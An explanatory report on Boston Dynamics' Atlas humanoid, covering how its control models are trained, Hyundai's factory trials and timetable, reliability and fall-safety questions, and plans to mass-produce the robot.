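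Across five difficult new tasks in simulation, the fine-tuned models matched the single-task models with less than 30 percent of the demonstrations. On one real-world task, setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations did better than a single-task model trained on all of them. If a plant would otherwise need 1,000 demonstrations to teach a robot a new station, it would need between 150 and 300 at these rates.

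The 15 percent figure comes from only one task, however, and the single-task model never set the whole table. The team therefore compared how many steps each model completed. By that measure, the fine-tuned model did significantly better on four of the five difficult real-world tasks. Partly completing a task may be a sign of progress in a laboratory, but it is worth very little on an assembly line. By the stricter measure of complete success, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on only two of the five tasks.

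The broadly trained model also needed fine-tuning. Without it, the model was never significantly better than the single-task model in the real-world comparisons, and was worse in three of the eight. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, even the fine-tuned model failed to move from its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. After the tests, the team found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have hurt the broadly trained model's performance.

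The advantage was larger when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks from the broad training, the fine-tuned models did significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the team altered the scene. This is encouraging for factories, where the lighting changes and people leave racks slightly out of place. The models also improved steadily with more training tasks, although the team tested this only in simulation.

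The experiment is good evidence that broad training reduces the work of adding a task. It is much weaker evidence about reliability, because the team chose tasks hard enough for the models to fail about half the time, so that differences between them would show up. A factory would choose easier tasks and collect more data for them, but it would also want a failure rate far below what the team was trying to measure.

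### The same kind of model on Atlas

The August 2025 work applied this approach to a humanoid. In the main demonstration, Atlas takes parts for Spot robots from a cart. It folds the legs and puts them on a shelf, pulls out a low bin for the face plates, then turns around to empty a second container into a truck. This requires it to step, squat and widen its stance as well as use its hands. One network controls the whole sequence, and the video is uncut.

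The job had three parts, and a new written instruction started each one, so the robot didn't decide on the sequence itself. Boston Dynamics also reports that the upper half of an Atlas, mounted on a stand, tied rope, spread a tablecloth and handled a 10-kilogram car tyre. It is hard to program a robot to handle cloth and rope by conventional methods because they change shape as the robot handles them.

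Boston Dynamics also found that it could play the network's movements 1.5 to 2 times faster without much loss of performance. This is promising because the robot copies its operator's pace, and an operator in a headset usually works more slowly than a person using their own hands. The account doesn't give success rates for any of these tasks, though, so it is hard to compare with TRI's experiment.

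Russ Tedrake, who led TRI's side of the project, expects the models to need fewer demonstrations as they improve, according to Toyota's announcement of the work. TRI's results partly support this. Researchers are also looking for other data to add to the demonstrations, and *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) examines this approach. But the Atlas results that Boston Dynamics publicised in 2026 mostly concern strength, balance and hands, and they rely more on the other method of training.

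### Practising in simulation

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and receives a reward for good results, suits movements that an operator would struggle to demonstrate. In early 2026, Boston Dynamics used it to teach Atlas to squat, pick up a small refrigerator, carry it and turn its torso 180 degrees to deliver it. An operator in a headset can't feel the refrigerator's weight, so they would find it hard to lean back by the right amount.

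The engineers began with a simple animation of the movement. They then defined a reward for staying close to the animation and for keeping the load in the right position between the grippers. At each moment the simulator calculates a reward r, and the training program adjusts the network to make the expected total as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

This is the standard formula for reinforcement learning. The number γ is slightly less than 1, so later rewards count a little less than earlier ones. The network learns to bend the robot's knees without being told how. It tries small variations, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely.

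Many simulated copies of Atlas practised at once, for a total of millions of hours. That is more than a thousand times the demonstration data in TRI's experiment, and a physical robot would have worn out before finishing. The engineers then tested the learned behaviour on the real robot, recorded what went wrong and corrected it in simulation.

Simulations are often inaccurate. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or a motor slightly weaker, so a network trained in only one version of the simulation may fail on the real robot. Boston Dynamics therefore randomly varied the weight of the refrigerator, the grip of the floor and the strength of the motors in simulation, and pushed the simulated robot during the lift. The network had to learn to detect what kind of refrigerator the robot was holding from how the robot's joints responded.

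The engineers trained Atlas on loads of 50 to 70 pounds, and it then moved a refrigerator that weighed more than 100 pounds with loose objects inside. That load was well above Atlas's sustained limit of 66 pounds. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the robot could do the lift "very consistently", but they do not say how many times it tried.

Their account also casts doubt on the company's sales claim, made in the specification sheet, that customers can adapt Atlas to their own application in less than a day. The company makes a similar claim about deploying new tasks within a day in its history of the robot. Rodriguez and colleagues describe training a behaviour in a day as a goal and admit that the refrigerator task took longer. Adapting an existing skill to a new rack may well be quicker than teaching a new one, but the one-day figure should be treated as a goal until a customer confirms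 it.

In November 2026, Boston Dynamics put wheels on Atlas. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026) quotes a report on how Andy Wu, a controls engineer, attached scooter wheels to the robot's ankles with a single custom part. Wu modeled each wheel in simulation as an ankle that could spin without limit. Atlas learned to roll, spin in place and switch between rolling and stepping in the simulation, and then did the same on real ground.

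Wheels would be useful in a factory because most of the floor is flat and rolling is faster than walking. The test also showed that the training method could be adapted to a changed body with very little extra engineering. The engineers concluded that combining reinforcement learning with conventional control worked better than either alone. That is plausible, but a video can't establish it without a measured comparison. Wu next wants to find out how the robot responds when an actuator fails, which probably matters more to anyone who has to work near it.

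### What Google DeepMind and Nvidia supply

Atlas's own models are better at carrying out instructions than at choosing them. The partnership with Google DeepMind is meant to help with choosing them. At the January launch, Boston Dynamics (2026) said that DeepMind's foundation models would give Atlas "greater cognitive capabilities". The Gemini Robotics family that DeepMind presented in 2025 includes one model that analyzes a scene and plans the steps of a job, and another that turns images and instructions into movement.

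In the Spot demonstration, people started each part with a new written instruction. A planning model could take over that work. It could detect that the cart was empty and instruct the robot to turn to the next container. It might also help with unfamiliar objects, because it was trained on vast amounts of text and images as well as robot recordings. In return, DeepMind gets to develop its models on very capable hardware.

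Boston Dynamics also works with TRI and with the Robotics and AI Institute, which Raibert founded and Hyundai funds. The collaboration with the institute, announced in Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning*, aims to develop dynamic movement that carries over to many tasks. The Robot Report wrote in January that it was unclear how the arrangement with DeepMind would affect these relationships. All of the partners may still have a role, since planning a job, using the hands and controlling the whole body are different problems, but someone has to make the parts work together.

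The product version of Atlas uses chips from Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. A robot needs a powerful computer on board so that it can react quickly, such as when a part slips out of its hand, without waiting for a distant data centre. Boston Dynamics also said in March 2025 that it was using Nvidia's simulation software, Isaac Lab, to train Atlas.

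Hyundai and Nvidia expanded their alliance in June 2026. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026) reports a plan to turn robotics research into industrial products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the companies were "very very close" to industrialising robotics, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells the chips. Like DeepMind, Nvidia works with other robot makers.

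### Can cameras and demonstrations teach touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and once directed MIT's AI laboratory, thinks the industry is collecting the wrong data. He argued in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that human dexterity depends on touch, which cameras don't record. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, although they could see their hands.

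Brooks also rejects the analogy with chatbots. Many robot makers hope that dexterity will emerge from training a large enough network on enough examples, as fluent language did. He says earlier successes with speech and images depended on decades of work on capturing and preparing data. Engineers have no comparable tradition for touch, so they don't yet know what to record.

The design of the 2025 Atlas model partly supports this. The headset gave operators feedback from the touch sensors, but the network received only camera images, joint positions and the instruction. An operator who felt a part slipping might tighten the grip, and the recording would include the tighter grip but not the sensation that caused it. The network would have to infer from the images when to squeeze. Boston Dynamics listed using touch to control grip force as future work.

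The company's engineers have since made part of the same criticism. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the dominant methods rely too heavily on cameras and have robots touch objects with little more than their fingertips. They add that vision alone is not enough to lift a refrigerator.

Cameras have arguably already taken robots further than Brooks's argument might suggest. TRI's robots attempted to core and slice an apple and to install a bicycle's brake rotor. But Boston Dynamics overstates what is possible when it writes, in its account of the Atlas model, "if you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it". Success on TRI's hardest tasks was low. The team did not test whether missing touch was the reason, but a person would rely on touch constantly in those tasks.

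Atlas could not see how heavy the refrigerator was, but it adapted to the load because its joints moved differently under a heavier one. Its joint readings therefore act as a crude sense of touch, which it learned to use in simulation, without human recordings of how lifting feels. It is doubtful whether this works for small objects, because a small nut that begins to slip hardly affects the finger joints, whereas a shifting refrigerator moves the whole body.

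The new Atlas hand also has a sense of touch, with pressure sensors across the fingertips and palm that measure where and how hard an object presses. Boston Dynamics is training the hand in simulation with reinforcement learning, varying friction, object shapes and motor strength, as it did for the refrigerator. According to Фокин, the company has run its first experiments in transferring these skills to the real hand. Contact between a fingertip and a small object is among the harder things to simulate accurately, so the method may not work for the hand even though it worked for the refrigerator.

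Other companies have shown robots doing even finer work. Kardoudi (2026) reports in *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* that a hand from the Chinese company Agilink learned to split strands of silk, thread a needle and stitch, with guidance from a master of Suzhou embroidery. This makes it risky to predict flatly that robots won't learn dexterity. But if the hand needed touch sensors, the demonstration also supports Brooks's claim that vision isn't enough.

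On the evidence so far, Brooks seems right about the limits of training on images alone but too pessimistic about what developers would do next. The dispute matters less for the first jobs Hyundai plans, such as moving large parts between racks, which requires a firm grip and a good view. It matters more for later jobs, because car assembly involves a lot of work that requires a sense of touch, such as pushing a plastic clip into a hidden slot until it clicks or feeding a cable through a door.

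### How much a video can prove

Most public evidence about Atlas comes from Boston Dynamics' own videos, which are better evidence about the robot's body than about its software. A single video of Atlas lifting a heavy refrigerator would be enough to show that its motors are strong enough, and a single video of it turning a nut with its fingertips would show that its fingers have the necessary range of movement.

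Viewers can't tell from a video what controls Atlas. The robot can work autonomously or be controlled by an operator wearing a headset or from a tablet, and all three may look the same. For years the company's most popular videos showed parkour and dancing that engineers had programmed in advance. TechTalks' *Why the boring new video of Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2025) argues that the duller footage of Atlas sorting Spot parts was more important because a learned model chose the movements. Viewers have to rely on the company's explanation to know that a model was in control.

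Videos also do not normally show the failed attempts. A robot that succeeds one time in five needs an average of five attempts to produce a successful take. An uncut recording is better evidence because it cannot combine the best moments of several attempts, but the company still chooses which recording to publish. It may also choose the objects, lighting and starting positions, which may be the same ones the robot trained on.

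Showing that a robot is reliable takes far more attempts than a short film can show. A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 attempts in a row without a failure, so an observer would need to see about 300 consecutive successes to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above 99 percent. For 99.9 percent, the observer would need to see about 3,000, which would take more than six full shifts at one part a minute.

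## The first factory trials in Georgia

Atlas first worked outside a laboratory in October 2025, at the Metaplant, the factory near Savannah, Georgia, where Hyundai builds electric and hybrid cars. *60 Minutes*, an American television news programme, filmed it there after Boston Dynamics invited the crew to watch it learn factory work, according to CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*. CBS broadcast the segment on 4 January 2026, the day before Boston Dynamics launched the product version of Atlas. The trial is better evidence than the company's own videos because outsiders witnessed it, although the timing of the broadcast suited the company.

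Atlas had to sort roof racks for the assembly line. It worked in the factory's parts warehouse, away from the line, according to heise's *Atlas sorts car parts*. The robot was a research model, 1.75 metres tall, while the product version is larger and meant for continuous commercial use, according to The Decoder. The trial therefore tested how Boston Dynamics teaches its robots more than the machine that Hyundai plans to use.

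Engineers had trained Atlas for the task rather than programming each step, heise reports. Scott Kuindersma, who then led robotics research at Boston Dynamics, said the work was now "more about teaching, and demonstrations, and machine learning than manual programming", according to American Bazaar. This matters for roof racks because a programmed arm needs every rack in the same position, while a trained network can adjust to one left at an angle.

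The accounts differ slightly on how far Atlas worked unaided. TTNews quotes a speaker in a clip as saying "He's working autonomously", and The Robot Report writes that Atlas practised the sorting without human help while workers watched. heise writes that it did so "largely" without help, so somebody may have stepped in. None of these accounts gives the number of racks, the time Atlas took or the mistakes it made. It is also unclear whether the assembly line used the racks Atlas had sorted.

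Kuindersma acknowledged that no humanoid could yet put on clothes, or pour a cup of coffee and walk with it, although he thought the path to such abilities was now clear. A car plant needs neither skill, but it has plenty of soft or flexible parts, such as door seals and cables, that bend like a sleeve rather than keeping their shape like a roof rack.

Work for Atlas is also hard to find at the Metaplant because the plant already has so many robots. The Robot Report counted more than 1,000 industrial robots and nearly 1,500 employees there. AJC's *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything* (2026) shows driverless machines carrying finished cars at the end of the line. Hyundai has presumably automated the easy jobs already, so many of those left for Atlas are jobs that conventional robots could not do, or could not do cheaply enough.

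### A practice factory beside the real one

Hyundai has since set up a permanent place for this kind of practice, the Robot Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), on the Metaplant site. It began pilot operations in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September, as Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026) summarises Boston Dynamics' announcement of the opening, which describes RMAC as a centre for testing and training Atlas before the robot joins Hyundai's car production. Lee names two kinds of work that Atlas is learning there: preparing materials for the plant's logistics and sorting parts into the order of assembly.

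A documentary that Boston Dynamics and Hyundai made with Bloomberg Media Studios shows the inside of the hall. According to The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026), car bodies, shelves and workbenches are laid out much like a production site. Atlas bends in front of a car and lifts a wheel and tyre with both arms. It also moves parts from a workbench, and at one point works around a vehicle with a second Atlas. Researchers stand right next to the robot and follow its movements on monitors.

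Viewers can't tell from the film how much of this Atlas does by itself. Trainers at RMAC control the robots by teleoperation, according to the company's announcement. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics vise un déploiement de 25 000 Atlas* (2026) goes further and describes the working robots there as teleoperated and not autonomous. Boston Dynamics uses teleoperation to record the demonstrations it trains its models on, so a training centre would use a lot of it even if the robots could already do some jobs unaided. Its use at RMAC therefore does not necessarily mean a step back from the October trial.

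Boston Dynamics has not announced how many robots RMAC has. If former employees were right that the company was making about four a month in the spring of 2026, the first fleet was probably small.

For now, RMAC mainly produces data. Recordings made there are used in the same cycle of demonstration, testing and retraining that Boston Dynamics used in 2025. According to The Korea Daily, Boston Dynamics argues that physical AI improves with more data, as language models do, and that Atlas therefore has to gain experience outside the laboratory. The racks and car bodies at RMAC resemble those in the plant, so the recordings should reflect Atlas's eventual job more closely than anything collected in Waltham.

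Hyundai intends RMAC to work with its Software-Defined Factory, a plant where common software connects machines and data. Both are supposed to train and validate the group's robots. Hyundai is also using data from its innovation centre in Singapore, according to 설 (2026), in *[정의선 취임 6년] ②공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI*. Engineers are checking in advance whether Atlas can identify parts, plan a path from camera images and adapt when its surroundings change.

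In a practice hall, however, no production line depends on the robot for its next part, and the people nearby are researchers who know what the robot may do. Training there may include few of the disruptions of a real shift, such as a forklift parked in the wrong place or a worker reaching into the same rack. Some of the most useful data may come only after the robots start work.

Hyundai plans to move RMAC into a new building about ten times as large. Lee and IT之家 both date the move to 2027. WardsAuto reports that Hyundai Motor's chief executive, José Muñoz, told investors the expansion would come by the end of 2026, but 2027 seems more likely because it comes from the announcements about the centre itself.

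### Parts sequencing, step by step

The first regular job for Atlas will be parts sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. A car assembly line builds different versions of a car one after another. The next car may need a black roof rack, the one after it a silver one, and the third none. Suppliers usually deliver each kind of rack in its own container, so somebody has to move the racks onto a cart in the order of the coming cars. The worker on the line can then always take the next one.

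Atlas first has to find the right part. The factory's software supplies the order, and the robot matches it to what it sees. Glare can hide an edge, one rack can cover another, and a left-hand part may look almost the same as the right-hand one. A barcode helps if it faces the camera. If the software is out of date, for instance because someone has pulled a car off the line for repair, Atlas may deliver the wrong part even when it picks the one ordered.

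It then has to grasp the part. A roof rack is long and fairly light, so if the hand closes too far from the middle, one end drops. Two racks may catch on each other and come out together. The hand has to grip tightly enough to keep the rack from slipping, but not so tightly that the rack gets scratched. Scratching is worse than slipping in one respect, because the robot may count the grasp as a success and pass on a damaged part.

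When Atlas turns while carrying a long part, the ends of the part swing through a wide arc and can hit a shelf, the cart or a person that the robot's body would have missed. If Atlas has to walk, it also has to watch the floor while the part blocks some of its view.

Finally, Atlas puts the rack in the correct slot, facing the right way and far enough in to stay there when the cart moves. If the robot skips a slot on a cart that workers empty strictly in order, every later rack is one place out, and each car gets the rack meant for its neighbour until somebody notices.

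A robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift with a 99 percent success rate fails on ten of them. That rate has to apply to all four steps combined. If the robot is 99 percent reliable at each step, it completes only about 96 percent of its parts (0.99⁴) and fails on about 39. To reach 99 percent overall, it needs to be about 99.75 percent reliable at every step.

How much these failures cost depends largely on how many of them need a person. Suppose that each one takes a worker two minutes to put right, and that failures are independent of each other:

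| Success per part | Failures in 1,000 parts | Chance of a shift without a failure | Robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | practically zero | 2 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 24 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 240 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 2,400 |

The last column is optimistic, since it leaves out walking time and the chance of two robots failing at once. Even so, a robot at 90 percent would save hardly any labour, while one at 99.9 percent might save a great deal. A 99 percent robot that notices and corrects nine out of ten of its failures without help needs a person as rarely as a 99.9 percent robot that can't recover. The dangerous failures are those Atlas doesn't notice, because the first person to find them may be the worker holding the wrong rack beside a moving car.

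China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, give a sense of where the industry stands. They require a robot to grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90 percent of the time, and fragile or easily deformed ones at least 85 percent, according to 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) in *从"各说各话"到"同尺可比"* (2026). E Lei, who works on standards at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led the drafting of one part, describes such figures as a minimum.

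### Figures for Spot and Stretch, but not for Atlas

Neither Boston Dynamics nor Hyundai has published how many parts Atlas sequences in an hour, how many it gets wrong, or how often a person has to intervene, for either the October trial or RMAC. Those three measurements would answer most of a factory manager's questions about Atlas. The figures the companies have published are specifications, such as how much the robot can lift and how long its battery lasts.

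The company is more open about its older robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026) reports that the new version of Stretch, which unloads lorry trailers, can move up to 1,000 boxes an hour, though the rate depends heavily on the boxes' weight and how neatly they are stacked. All versions of Stretch together have worked more than 100,000 hours.

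The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that two four-legged Spot robots have walked about 900 kilometres at a Singapore plant of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries since April 2026 and carried out more than 90,000 inspections, with a mission success rate of 99 percent. That rate doesn't indicate how reliable Atlas will be, because Spot mostly walks up to equipment and looks at it. If Spot misses a reading, it can usually go back later, and it seldom has to pick anything up.

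Even a rough count of errors from the October trial would have been informative. A company understandably does not publish error rates for a robot still in training, since they would be poor at first and competitors would quote them for years, but this trial was already good enough to show on television.

GlobalFoundries may be the first outside manufacturer to learn more when it begins testing Atlas at its main sites early in 2027. This will be the robot's first trial beyond the car industry. The two companies first want to find tasks that a humanoid could do in a chip plant, determine what it would need to work there, and start training Atlas on some of those tasks, so measured results would have to come later.

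### From sorting in 2028 to assembly by 2030

Hyundai set out a timetable for the types of work Atlas will do at CES in January 2026. Atlas will start with parts sequencing at the Metaplant in 2028, move on to assembling components by 2030, and later take over jobs involving heavy loads and repetitive movements, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*. Hyundai confirmed the 2028 start in a robotics strategy statement in July, IT之家 reports.

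It makes sense for the robot to start with sequencing before moving to assembly. Sequencing takes place beside the line, and a cart can hold racks for many cars, so the robot can pause for a minute without stopping production. On the line itself, a car leaves the station after a fixed time whether or not the robot has finished. Assembly also requires more precision. A slot on a cart may be a few centimetres wider than the part, while a bolt or a plastic clip has to go in to within a millimetre or so. Sequencing mistakes are visible and easy to undo, but a badly fitted component may be hidden behind a panel and reach a customer.

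The timetable that Hyundai announced starts with tasks whose safety and quality benefits the company considers proven, so the most appealing reason for using humanoids, sparing people dangerous and exhausting work, comes last. 설 writes instead that Hyundai will begin with high-risk processes, including the assembly of heavy parts, which doesn't fit that timetable.

Progress so far gives some reason to doubt the dates. Atlas practised sequencing in October 2025, and in November 2026 it was still learning and verifying car-plant tasks at RMAC. That is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that Atlas can learn most tasks in less than a day. The delay is probably partly because the product version has a different body from the trial robot, so engineers had to repeat some of the work. Making a robot reliable also takes much longer than getting it to succeed once. Sequencing in 2028 still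 seems achievable, at least at a few stations, because the job is narrow and Hyundai controls the whole building. Assembly by 2030 is much more ambitious, since Boston Dynamics would have about two years to progress from placing parts in slots to fitting them into cars.

### Stopping a robot that can fall

An ordinary factory robot arm is simple to make safe. A fence keeps people away while it runs, and pressing the emergency stop cuts the power and locks the joints with brakes. The arm then stays where it is because it is bolted to the floor.

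A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If someone cuts the power to Atlas, the 90-kilogram robot may fall, possibly while holding a 30-kilogram part. The top of a rigid pole of length L that tips over from standing hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole as tall as Atlas, 1.9 metres, that is about 7.5 metres per second, or 27 kilometres an hour. This is only a rough guide because a real robot would partly crumple at the joints, but nobody should be standing within about two metres.

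The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot gets into a stable position before switching off its motors. Agility Robotics, an American competitor, showed one version in September 2026. Its Digit 5 watches for people and can avoid them, stop or sit down, as Tangermann (2026) describes in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Sitting down removes most of the danger of a fall, but it takes time. It also requires the computer, sensors and leg motors to be working, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the emergency.

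The time matters because a robot without a fence has to react while the person is still some way off. The simplest version of the calculation is

S = v × (t₁ + t₂)

where S is the distance at which the robot must begin to react, v is the person's walking speed, t₁ is the time the robot needs to detect the person, and t₂ is the time it needs to become safe. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If detection takes 0.2 seconds and an arm stops in 0.3, the distance is 0.8 metres. If a humanoid needs two seconds to sit down, it is 3.5 metres. In a busy parts area somebody would come that close every few minutes, and each time the robot would stop working.

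Slower movement is safer but reduces output. The Chinese standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. A robot that handles 1,000 parts in an eight-hour shift has just under 29 seconds for each. If the shelf is five metres from the cart, walking there and back at that speed takes 20 seconds, which leaves less than nine for finding, grasping and placing the part. Atlas can avoid much of this walking by turning at the waist between a shelf and a cart, if the plant puts them close enough together.

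To protect people nearby, Boston Dynamics relies on the human detection and fenceless guarding described in its specifications. It has not published figures on how reliably Atlas detects people or how long it takes to reach a safe position. The RMAC documentary shows researchers standing beside the robot, but this does not establish whether it is safe around factory staff, because the researchers know the machine and are watching it closely, unlike a line worker walking past with a box.

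No international standard yet sets safety requirements for such a robot. The existing standards for industrial robots, driverless trucks and service robots do not cover industrial machines that have to balance, so the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed a new one, ISO 25785-1, in *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. It will apply to robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*.

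In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, and ISO had just begun consulting its experts on it. The committee must still agree on the text, at least 75 percent of voting national bodies must approve it as a draft international standard, and the final version then goes to another vote (ISO, 2026). Novanta, a supplier of robot components that takes part in the drafting, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication around the middle of 2028, the year Hyundai wants Atlas to start work. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, described the rules for humanoids working without fences as nowhere near ready.

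Research has not filled the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, including avoiding collisions and coping with falls and broken hardware. Far fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology. A separate international standard for legged robots, which iXBT reported in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), sets tests for how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot that passes may fall less often, but it is not necessarily safe when it falls.

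Hyundai does not have to wait for ISO's standard, because such standards are generally voluntary. It could put Atlas to work based on its own risk assessment, though it would have to convince inspectors, insurers and its own workers without a common benchmark. ISO's draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely controlled by a person, so it may not cover Atlas while a trainer is steering it at RMAC.

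ISO 25785-1, when finished, would cover only the robot. ISO will develop a separate second part on how factories fit such robots into their work. That part may matter more to Hyundai, because a robot that needs two clear metres in which to fall fits easily in an empty bay but is very hard to accommodate beside a busy aisle.

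## The plan to build 30,000 robots a year

Hyundai Motor Group announced in April 2025 that it would buy "tens of thousands" of robots from its subsidiary, according to Boston Dynamics (2025). At CES in January 2026, the group presented a plan for a new American factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. On 18 May, Hyundai's strategy chief Kim Heung-soo told investors in Boston that more than 25,000 Atlas robots would go to Hyundai and Kia plants, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* reports. Hyundai wants to supply its own plants before it sells to outsiders, so that the factory has orders from the start.

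At a separate investor event on the same day, Kia's chief executive, Song Ho-sung, gave the order in which the plants will get Atlas. The robot will start at the Metaplant in 2028 and reach Kia's Georgia plant in 2029, according to The Investor, a South Korean business outlet. The Asia Business Daily puts the Georgia date in the second half of 2029. In August, *현대차그룹, 철강부터 로봇까지⋯美 밸류체인 완결 나선다* (최, 2026) added Hyundai's Alabama plant between the two.

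### A yearly capacity and a total

The factory could make 30,000 robots a year once it is fully running. The press has often confused this annual capacity with the 25,000 figure, which is the total number of robots due to be put to work. Hyundai has published no date by which all 25,000 will be at work. In September, Lee said only that it would happen "over the next few years".

The Investor divides Hyundai's planned 25,000 robots by the factory's yearly capacity of 30,000 and concludes that Hyundai's own plants would take about 83 percent of the yearly output. That would be true only if Hyundai installed all 25,000 in one year. If it spread them over five years, it would take 5,000 a year, or a sixth of what the factory could make. eWeek's *Hyundai Plans 25,000 ‘Atlas’ Humanoid Robots for Factories by 2028* (2026) makes a different mistake in its headline, which gives 2028 as the deadline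 for all 25,000 robots when it is the year the first ones start work at the first plant.

The first plants could not use 25,000 robots. At the Metaplant, that would be about 17 robots per employee. heise online's *Hyundai to deploy 25,000 Atlas robots from Boston Dynamics in factories* places all of them in American plants, but Lee writes of production lines worldwide, which is much more plausible.

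In October, Amanda McMaster, who had returned to her job as chief financial officer, gave a larger figure in an interview reported by Estrada (2026) in *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*. She said Hyundai had committed to about 50,000 robot deployments at Hyundai Motor and Kia sites, which gave Boston Dynamics "planning certainty". Hyundai may have doubled its plan in five months, or the figure may include Spot and Stretch, since Estrada refers to robots in general and not only to Atlas. It is also unclear how binding the commitment is, and a parent company can change its mind more easily than an outside customer with a signed contract.

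The figure of 30,000 may not refer only to Atlas. Axios describes it as 30,000 Atlas humanoids, but Boston Dynamics wrote in January of a factory for 30,000 "robots". If the factory also makes Spot and Stretch, its capacity for Atlas is below 30,000.

Even 50,000 robots would keep the factory busy for only 20 months at full capacity. After that, Hyundai would mostly be replacing worn-out machines. If an Atlas lasts eight years, which is a guess, a fleet of 50,000 would need 6,250 replacements a year. A factory this large therefore makes sense only if Boston Dynamics finds many customers outside the group. Lee reports that the company is talking to businesses in aerospace, semiconductors, food and several other industries, but these talks may not lead to orders.

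### From four a month to one a day

Former employees told Jones that Boston Dynamics was making about four Atlas robots a month in early 2026, or about 48 a year. The planned capacity is about 625 times as large. The comparison is a little unfair because the company was switching from the prototype to the product version at the time, and output usually drops during such a change.

Boston Dynamics gave a much higher figure on 14 October 2026, when it released a video of its Waltham workshop and said it could now build one robot a day. It wants to cut the time per robot to about an hour in 2027, according to VnExpress' *Bên trong nhà máy sản xuất robot hình người của Boston Dynamics* (2026), which follows a report by the technology site Interesting Engineering.

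One robot per working day is about 250 a year, roughly five times the earlier rate. But the company was describing its capacity, which may be higher than its actual output. The statement could also refer to the time needed to assemble a robot from finished parts, and making the parts may take much longer. Boston Dynamics has not published how many Atlas robots it has delivered.

The goals are easier to compare as yearly numbers. The calculation below assumes 250 working days a year and shifts of eight hours:

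| Rate | Robots a year | Increase needed to reach 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Four a month (early 2026) | 48 | 625 times |
| One a day (October 2026) | 250 | 120 times |
| One an hour, one shift (goal for 2027) | 2,000 | 15 times |
| One an hour, two shifts | 4,000 | 7.5 times |

To make 30,000 robots a year in two shifts, a factory has to finish one every eight minutes, which is slow for a car company. 최 gives the Metaplant's planned capacity as 500,000 cars a year, or roughly one every half minute on the same schedule. Hyundai knows how to run an assembly line at that speed, but it has less experience with a product whose design is still changing. Atlas got a new hand only in October.

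Boston Dynamics itself has never made anything in comparable numbers. It says it has deployed more than 2,000 Spot and Stretch robots over five years, or about 400 a year. The factory would have to make about 2,500 robots a month, a few hundred more than the company has deployed in its whole commercial history.

The Waltham workshop's methods also do not scale easily. VnExpress describes engineers and machinists working side by side, cutting gears and other precision parts on site instead of ordering them from specialised suppliers. A new part can reach assembly the same day or the next, so an engineer can ask for a change in the morning and test it soon afterwards. This is an excellent way to improve a design, but in mass production, a supplier that has paid for moulds and automated machines wants the part to stay the same for years.

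### What the two new buildings will make

The new building in Waltham is the more certain of the company's two expansion projects. Boston Dynamics (2026) plans to invest $100 million in it, supported by a $25 million award from the state of Massachusetts, and to create 1,250 jobs by 2033. The building will bring together operations from three nearby sites and house research, training and manufacturing for Atlas, Spot and Stretch. The company expects to move in in stages from mid-2027.

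Boston Dynamics has not announced how many robots the building will make. The mix of uses suggests development and moderate production, which would fit the goal of one Atlas an hour. The company would have to increase its output eightfold in the same year that it moves machines and staff from three sites into a building under renovation, which will make the increase harder.

The other factory is supposed to build the 30,000 robots, and much less is known about it. Axios reported in January that it would be at the Metaplant, but in May Hyundai did not name a production site to investors, according to heise online. As late as 22 September, an official told Lee that the group was "planning" the factory.

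The $26 billion investment in the United States by 2028 that is usually mentioned with the robot factory also covers car production and a steelworks in Louisiana, which alone costs $5.8 billion, as 최 reports. The robot factory's share is not public.

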